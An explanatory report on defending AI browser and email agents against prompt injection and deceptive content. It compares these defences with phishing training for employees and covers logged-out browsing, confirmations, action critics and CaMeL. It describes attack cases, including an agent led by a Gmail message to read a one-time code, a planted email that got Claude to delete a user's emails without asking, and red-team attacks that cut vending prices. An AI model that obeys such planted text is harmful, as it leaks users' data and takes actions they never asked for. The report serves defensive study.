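| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The ranking does not include GPT-6.2 Astra. Its label "k=5" indicates five runs or attempts per case, but it is unclear whether the rates are the share of all runs that succeeded or the share of cases with at least one success. The error margins of several leading models overlap, so models ranked next to each other, such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, could swap places in another sample.

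Opus 5's 10.0% here and its 0% as a browser agent are both plausible, since the tasks, attacks and safeguards differ. PromptArmor sells security services and promotes its benchmark as unusually successful at breaking leading models, so its attacks are probably harder to resist than most that an agent would meet on Reddit, though a determined attacker would also choose the attacks that work best.

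### Written advice in the system prompt

Retraining a model takes its maker's resources, but anyone who sets up an agent can give it written advice, usually in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Litvak tested how much these instructions matter with 11 models, ten system prompts and 2,000 invented emails, half of them phishing. The models made 220,000 decisions in all about whether to go ahead with an email's links or block them. The phishing emails were ordinary attempts to deceive people and contained no injections.

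GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, let through 97% of the phishing emails when its instructions emphasised efficiency and fewer than 1% when they emphasised security. No form of training in the employee experiments had nearly as large an effect.

A cautious prompt can also make an agent block genuine emails. Instructions giving the same permission to override a rule raised the rate of these false alarms by 2.6 percentage points on one model and by 65 on another. After penalising false alarms, Litvak found that only four of the 110 combinations of model and prompt were attractive for actual use.

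Precise advice also created a weakness. Some prompts told the model to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. With the best of these prompts, a model caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly blocked 3.8% of the genuine ones. The false alarm rate was low partly because 98.4% of the genuine emails in the test had matching domains, which is not true of ordinary email. When the phishing emails had matching domains too, the catch rate fell by up to half. Litvak examined detailed explanations that models gave for letting such emails through and found that 98% followed the rule they had been given, which was wrong for that attack.

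Some models that detected phishing emails well with general safety instructions did worse when told to concentrate on particular signs. Their detection rates fell by up to 19 percentage points. The narrower instructions seem to have replaced a broader assessment of the emails.

The domain rule would not help on a social platform, because every comment on Reddit comes from Reddit's domain, whoever wrote it. An agent's developer would have to give it more general advice, such as checking a support address with the manufacturer before typing a password. No test has measured how well such advice would work against a planted comment. Litvak's emails and those in Tan and colleagues' AgentPhishing are closer to direct messages than to comments, as are the email scenarios in SCAM, a 2026 benchmark from the password manager company 1Password that tests agents against social engineering while they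 work.

General advice may work better against deception than against injection. In *SEA*, the simulated con artist test, GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt resisted almost all attacks that relied on lies alone, but failed in nearly half of the tasks when the attacker also planted instructions. This is one model in one test, but the result makes sense. Advice can help a model decide which claims to doubt, but it is text in the same stream as the attacker's instructions, and the model may follow either. Training changes how the model responds to that stream.

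### One thousand people and one thousand copies

A company has to train each employee separately, and most employees close the training page. An update to a model applies to every copy, but the copies also share any weaknesses the update leaves.

Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 agents read the same lures, and both groups fail 2% of the time on average. The people are all different and fail independently, but the agents are identical, so a lure works on all of them or on none.

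| | 1,000 varied people | 1,000 identical agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims per lure | 20 | 20 |
| Victims of a typical lure | 11–29 | None |
| Chance that a lure catches nobody | Practically zero | 98% |
| Victims of the most successful of 100 lures | About 30 | 1,000, with a probability of 87% |

An attacker who posts one lure at random can expect 20 victims in either group, but one who tries 100 lures and keeps the best will do far better against the agents.

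Real groups fall between these extremes. If *n* readers each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two readers' failures is *r*, the standard deviation of the number of victims is

√( *n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *r*] )

With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.02, the standard deviation is 4.4 victims when *r* is 0 and 140 when *r* is 1. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 44, ten times the figure for independent readers, so even a little similarity between readers makes the number of victims much less predictable.

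People's failures are also correlated. At UC San Diego Health, the most effective lure caught 17 times as many people as the least effective, because employees share an interest in their vacation. Agents are also less alike than the example assumes. They work on different tasks, and the same model can give different answers to the same input. Their system prompts differ too, and in Litvak's test, changing the prompt took one model from near-total resistance to near-total failure. An attack that works on a model in one company's product may therefore fail on the same model in another's.

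Still, attackers can exploit the similarity by practising on a copy. OpenAI demonstrated this on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulation of the agent, then used them on the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to be sold for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. A phisher can test an email on a few people, but they may report it, and their reactions are a poor guide to how a particular stranger will respond.

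Products with different names can run on the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). A weakness in how that model reads web pages could therefore affect users of both, unless a safeguard blocked the attack.

Whether an update makes up for the shared weakness depends on how quickly it comes. Suppose an attacker plants a lure that works on all 1,000 agents in a thread that a different ten of them open each day. If the agents' maker fixes the weakness two days after the lure appears, 20 agents will have fallen for it, the same as the average for people. If the fix takes 30 days, the number is 300. Perplexity could respond quickly to the flaw in Comet because Brave reported it before anyone was known to have exploited it. In a real attack, work on a fix can't start until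 somebody notices that something went wrong.

### Memory, experience and reporting

People can learn from being deceived, though the experiments suggest that many don't. In Lain and colleagues' study, 31% of the employees who clicked on one simulated phishing email clicked on at least one more. At UC San Diego Health, hundreds of people who had avoided seven simulated phishing emails fell for the eighth.

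An agent without memory between sessions can't learn from an attack. If it falls for a comment on Monday, it will be no better protected when it opens the same thread on Tuesday. Some agents keep notes from earlier sessions, which could record that a site turned out to be fake. These notes can help an agent as experience helps an employee, but only if attackers can't write to them. The model reads its notes as text, like everything else, so an attacker who planted a false one could influence the agent long after a moderator deleted the original comment.

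Employees can also warn each other. Lain and colleagues gave more than 21,000 people a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on a given simulated phishing email arrived within five minutes, and 30–40% within half an hour. They estimated that a phishing email sent to 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, the first probably within five minutes. Over the last five months of the study, employees' reports were enough to identify 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. A workforce can therefore protect itself even if training barely improves it, because only one person has to notice the attack and report it.

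Many models that resist an injection don't report it. However, an agent's software can report a suspicious page even if the model doesn't, and it can check far more pages than any company's staff could.

Most of the alarms from the classifier that Chen and colleagues studied were false, but people also raise many false alarms. Of the 7,191 real emails that employees reported in Lain and colleagues' study, about half were harmless, a third were spam or unwanted newsletters, and 18% were phishing or other threats. The company passed the reports through a second filter, which left its IT staff only about 1.5 emails a day to check. An agent's maker could filter alarms the same way and protect all its customers after a single good report, but only if its agents send it their alarms.

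### Whether user training has a counterpart

The claim that user training has no counterpart for agents reflects a real difference between staff and agents. A hospital can tell its staff this morning about a scam that targeted another hospital yesterday, but it can't retrain Claude or GPT. It can add a warning to an agent's instructions, but the warning may be so broad that the agent blocks useful pages, or so narrow that the next attacker can get around it. A good employee may also recognise a new scam from experience, ask a colleague and remember the answer next month. Most agents do none of this unless somebody builds it in.

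Training a model on attacks, however, serves the same purpose as training staff, and is probably more effective. Companies train staff so that fewer will act on a lure. At UC San Diego Health, this cut the failure rate by about 12%. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attack success rate on the Gray Swan test fell by 64%. Not all of that drop is due to training against injection, because the newer model also improved for other reasons, but the staff's improvement was small even in a controlled programme.

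The claim is therefore wrong that agents can't be trained, though it is right that their users can't train them. It is also stronger for deception than for injection, because GPT-Red's exercises and nearly all the figures companies publish concern planted instructions, and a false statement about a printer's support page contains none. Some models already resist lies well, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in AgentPhishing, but nobody has shown whether it did so because it was trained on attacks or because it is a better model in general.

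User training also still matters when people use agents. If an agent stops to ask whether it should enter a password on a page it found through Reddit, the user has to decide, and may have closed the training page after ten seconds.

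## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Filters and training both let some attacks through, so banks, employers and software makers also limit the harm a person can do after falling for one. OpenAI recommends treating agents the same way and compares them with customer service staff. A support worker who can grant refunds will sometimes believe a false story, so the company caps the refunds one worker can give, which limits the loss even when nobody spots the lie.

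In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a source and a sink. The source is a way to influence the agent, such as a forum comment. The sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending a message. An agent that reads forums will always encounter sources, so measures to limit what a deceived agent can do mostly remove sinks or add a check before the agent can use them.

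### Passwords, passkeys and payment limits

A password manager stores each password with its site's address and offers to fill it in only there. A fake login page has a different address, so the manager doesn't offer the password, however convincing the page looks. A passkey replaces the password with a pair of matching digital keys. The website keeps the public key, and the user's device or password manager keeps the secret key and uses it to answer a new challenge at each login. The browser uses a passkey only on the site it belongs to, and the site never receives the secret key, so a fake page can't steal it.

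Other measures limit the loss. A bank can cap a customer's daily payments, and a company can require a second employee to approve a large invoice. How well all these measures work for an agent depends on what it can already access.

| Measure | Still works with an agent if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Password manager | It fills the password straight into the page | The user has given the agent the password as text |
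| Passkey | The agent lands on a fake login page | The account is already open |
| One-time code sent by email | The agent can't read the mailbox | The mailbox is open in the agent's browser |
| Payment limit | The bank or wallet enforces it | The attacker wants data, or a sum below the limit |
| Second approval | A person gives it on a separate device | The person approves without checking |

Many of the agents tested on fake login pages and shops held the user's details as text and could type them into any page, with no software checking that the page's address was the right one. An account that is already logged in causes a different problem, because the site won't ask for the password again. In the attack on Comet that Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated, Gmail was already open, so the agent found the one-time code in the mailbox without needing a password.

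Of the defenses against phishing, payment limits transfer best to agents, since they apply whether a person or an agent is paying, and whatever the payer believes. A $1,000 daily limit on Grok's wallet would have cut the loss of at least $150,000 through Bankrbot by more than 99%.

Password managers can work for agents if the model never handles the password. With 1Password for Claude, the agent requests a login when it reaches a login page. The user sees which login it has requested and approves or refuses with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Anthropic. 1Password then fills the details directly into the page. Claude stops reading the page until the details are filled in, and can access only the logins the user approved for the task, according to 1Password's setup guide. Chrome's agent has no direct access to stored passwords either, and Parker says the agent asks the user before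 signing in through Google's password manager.

These designs keep the password secret, but the agent can use the account after login. If a planted comment then misleads the agent, other measures have to limit what it does.

### Browsing logged out and staying on the task's sites

The simplest measure is to keep the agent out of accounts it doesn't need. Willison notes that OpenAI's Atlas browser has a logged-out mode, in which the agent can't use the browser's existing cookies (the small files that keep a user logged in) or enter an account without specific approval. OpenAI recommends this mode for any task that doesn't require an account. For logged-in use, its security chief, quoted by Willison, recommended "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". Anthropic suggests giving Claude a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

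An agent can't fetch private data it has no access to, even if its model follows an attacker's instructions. In early tests reported in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in its visual browser, but resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch private data and pass it on. OpenAI tested the model without the product's other safeguards, and newer models resist injection better.

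An agent that browses while logged out can't do tasks such as answering messages or changing an order. Some public content is also harder for it to reach, because Reddit is putting more of its site behind a login.

Limiting the agent to relevant sites is less restrictive. In Chrome's full design, the site limits also control where data can go, because the agent can pass what it has read only to sites where it may click and type. A comment can't directly influence which sites are added, because the component that chooses them never reads it. The single list in Chrome's first version gives weaker protection. Like OpenAI, Chrome stops its agent from opening a web address the agent has written itself unless the address is already public. Parker gives no figures for how many attacks these limits stop or how many ordinary tasks they interrupt.

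ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes much further. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research, file downloads and live connections to other services, and lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages. Users therefore give up the web agent altogether. OpenAI first offered the mode to organisations and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026, but says most users don't need it. The mode closes routes by which data could leave, though OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it prevents every leak. Planted text in a stored page can still influence an answer (The Next Web, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*).

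### Asking before buying or sending

Most agent browsers let the agent work until it reaches a risky step, which preserves more of their usefulness. OpenAI, Parker and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describe where their agents stop.

| Agent | Asks the user before | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Buying something or sending an email | On sensitive sites, it pauses if the user leaves the tab |
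| Chrome's agent | Opening banking or medical sites, signing in with stored passwords, paying, or sending messages | A work log shows each step, and the user can take over |
| Claude in Chrome | Downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting an authorisation | It may not buy things, create accounts or permanently delete files or emails |

These stops are fairly reliable in ordinary use. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. For payments, changes to permissions and high-stakes messages, the rate was 99.9–100%. But these tests measured the agent's own mistakes, so they don't show how often it would ask for confirmation during an attack.

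An agent that decides when to ask for approval can be tricked into not asking. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes an early test in which Claude read an email that seemed to come from the user's employer, and deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic's later safeguards stopped that attack. A fixed rule in the browser is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Chrome uses a fixed list to decide which banking and medical sites need approval, but for purchases and messages Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause". Fixed rules are also quick to change. Gavish says Google can update the ones in its office apps faster than it can retrain a model.

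In Chrome, another model called the User Alignment Critic checks each action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives a description of the action but not the page, so planted text can't reach it directly. If the user asked for a summary and the agent proposes to send an email, the critic should veto the action. The agent then makes a new plan, and can hand control back to the user after repeated vetoes. The critic has a simpler task than the main model but less information, and Parker doesn't report how often it is right. Wu and colleagues' defence also compares each action with the user's task.

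### How well people notice a misled agent

A confirmation request protects users only if they refuse harmful actions. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people notice that an agent is misleading them. On HAT-Lab, a realistic test platform built for the study, 303 people worked with agents on tasks such as choosing a job applicant, answering emails or researching a question. Each person did three of nine tasks, and every task contained an attack on the agent. In one, hidden text in a CV changed the agent's ranking of the applicants. The researchers didn't tell participants to look for attacks, but asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual.

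Most participants missed the problem, whichever of three kinds of warning they saw. The share who noticed something or were unsure was 8.6% with a single notice at the start, 20% with a small reminder beside every answer, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Fewer could describe the attack correctly, from 2.7% with the notice to 17.2% with the alert.

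The study is less clear about which warning is best. Its methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. With either set of group sizes, the alert did better than the notice by more than chance would easily explain, but the difference between the alert and the reminder could well be chance. Every task included an attack, so the study can't show how often people would report a problem when nothing was wrong.

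The alert helped most when people could check the agent's work quickly.

| Task | Noticed with a notice at the start | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question from web sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | 7.9% | 15% |

The percentages with the alert are consistent with groups of 20 people, so they are rough. But Li and colleagues' explanation is plausible. A person can read through a letter in a minute but has to look up other fares to spot an inflated one. Some people who missed an attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

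HAT-Lab mostly tested whether people noticed a bad answer. They might do better when asked to approve a particular payment, because they have something more definite to check. The closest evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. They blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 89%, according to the software site Hyrax. The share that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

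The protection from confirmations depends on both the agent and the user:

share of harmful actions stopped = chance that the agent asks × chance that the user refuses

If an agent asks for confirmation 91% of the time and its user refuses 13.6% of harmful requests, confirmations stop about 12% of harmful actions. Always asking would raise this only to 13.6%. The 91% and 13.6% figures come from different products, and people may recognise a strange purchase more easily than a dangerous command. Still, the user looks like the weaker part of the defence, and asking more often could weaken it further.

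Anthropic has responded by having software approve most actions. "Automatically approve" is now the default in the newer version of the Claude in Chrome side panel, where a classifier checks each action and the agent asks the user only when needed. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% against its current safeguards in an internal test that combines known attack techniques. Users may also have more attention for each request when there are fewer of them.

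Asking the user to approve an action works best when the mistake is obvious. In a demonstration by OpenAI, a planted email made Atlas's agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. A user asked to approve that letter would probably not do so, but a slightly inflated fare would be much easier to miss.

### Keeping a stranger's words out of the plan

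Site limits and confirmations restrict an agent after planted text has entered its model. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, instead keeps that text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

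| Step | What happens | Who reads the email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A "privileged" model turns the user's request into a short program | Nobody |
| 2 | An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email | Nobody |
| 3 | A "quarantined" model, which can't use any tools, finds an address in the email | The quarantined model |
| 4 | The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records where it came from | Nobody |
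| 5 | The interpreter checks the tag against a rule, then sends the reminder, refuses or asks the user | Nobody |

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before any model read the email. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023, but the quarantined model could still return the wrong address, and the program would then send the reminder to a stranger. With CaMeL's tags, the program sends the reminder without asking only if the user already trusts the address. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

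The tags record both the source of a piece of data and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs. It ranks sources from most to least trusted: the program's own fixed text, the user, outside tools and the quarantined model. Each new piece of data takes the rank of its least trusted ingredient:

rank of result = max(ranks of inputs)

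A higher rank here means less trust. An address that the quarantined model extracted therefore stays untrusted even if the program copies it or combines it with the user's own words. The checker can then test a rule such as

AG(send message → recipient trusted)

where AG means "at every step of every possible run". If some run would break the rule, the checker returns that run as a counterexample and the privileged model tries to repair the program. The agent hasn't yet sent or changed anything, so there is nothing to undo. The check can also reject safe programs, because it simplifies loops.

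CaMeL is harder to apply to a web agent because the agent normally looks at each page before choosing its next click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model planned in advance for many possible situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. A quarantined model then identified from the screen which situation applied. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for office tasks with simpler tools.

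This protection made the system much less useful. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, although some small open models improved by up to 19%. Page content couldn't add actions to the plan, but false content could still mislead the quarantined model and so change which of the planned actions the agent took. CaMeL's rules are less help here because a click, unlike a "send email" command, doesn't always do the same thing. It may open a menu or place an order. Foerster and colleagues therefore left the rules out.

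Google says CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic. However, Chrome's main model still reads web pages while it plans, so Chrome lacks CaMeL's guarantee that planted text can't add an action. CaMeL also requires someone to write and maintain its rules, and its designers acknowledge that users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs make a similar trade-off by deliberately preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

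### Summarising a thread while email is open

Suppose a user has email open in one tab and a forum thread about a printer in another, and asks an agent to summarise the thread. One comment contains an instruction to copy something from the user's email into a public reply, and a false claim that the printer's manufacturer has moved its support page to a new address.

| Measure | Effect on the attempt to copy the email | What remains |
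|---|---|---|
| Password manager or passkey | None, since the email is already open | Both parts of the attack |
| Browsing logged out | Stops it, since the agent can't open the mailbox | The false claim |
| Access to the forum only | Stops it, since the mailbox is on another site | The false claim |
| Confirmation before posting | Stops the reply if the agent asks and the user refuses | The agent may already have read the email, and the false claim remains |
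| Check of each action against the task | Should stop it, since a summary doesn't require email | The false claim, and any action that the check misjudges |
| CaMeL | Stops it, since the plan is only to fetch the thread and summarise it | The false claim |
| Lockdown Mode | Stops it, since the agent can't run | ChatGPT may repeat the false claim from a stored copy of the thread |

Several measures can protect the email, and a user who only wants a summary loses little by using the agent logged out or limiting it to the forum. None of them removes the false claim. A summary has to draw on what commenters wrote, so even in CaMeL the quarantined model must read the comment and may repeat it. Spending caps and confirmation prompts don't help if the agent only writes a paragraph, because it makes no payment and sends no message.

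The harm then depends on what the user does with the summary. If the user follows the false address to a fake login page, a password manager will offer no password and a passkey won't work. These defences protect the user again because the user, not the agent, is now logging in. They don't help if the comment gives bad advice that requires no login, such as a useless repair. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a planted listing leads an agent to recommend the wrong apartment.

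A user who has delegated the reading may not think to question the result. In HAT-Lab's web research task, about one person in ten spotted a problem after seeing only the notice at the start, but half did when an alert interrupted them. An agent could make its summary easier to check by attributing the new support address to a single commenter and linking to the comment. The user could then check the address on the manufacturer's website without reading the whole thread.
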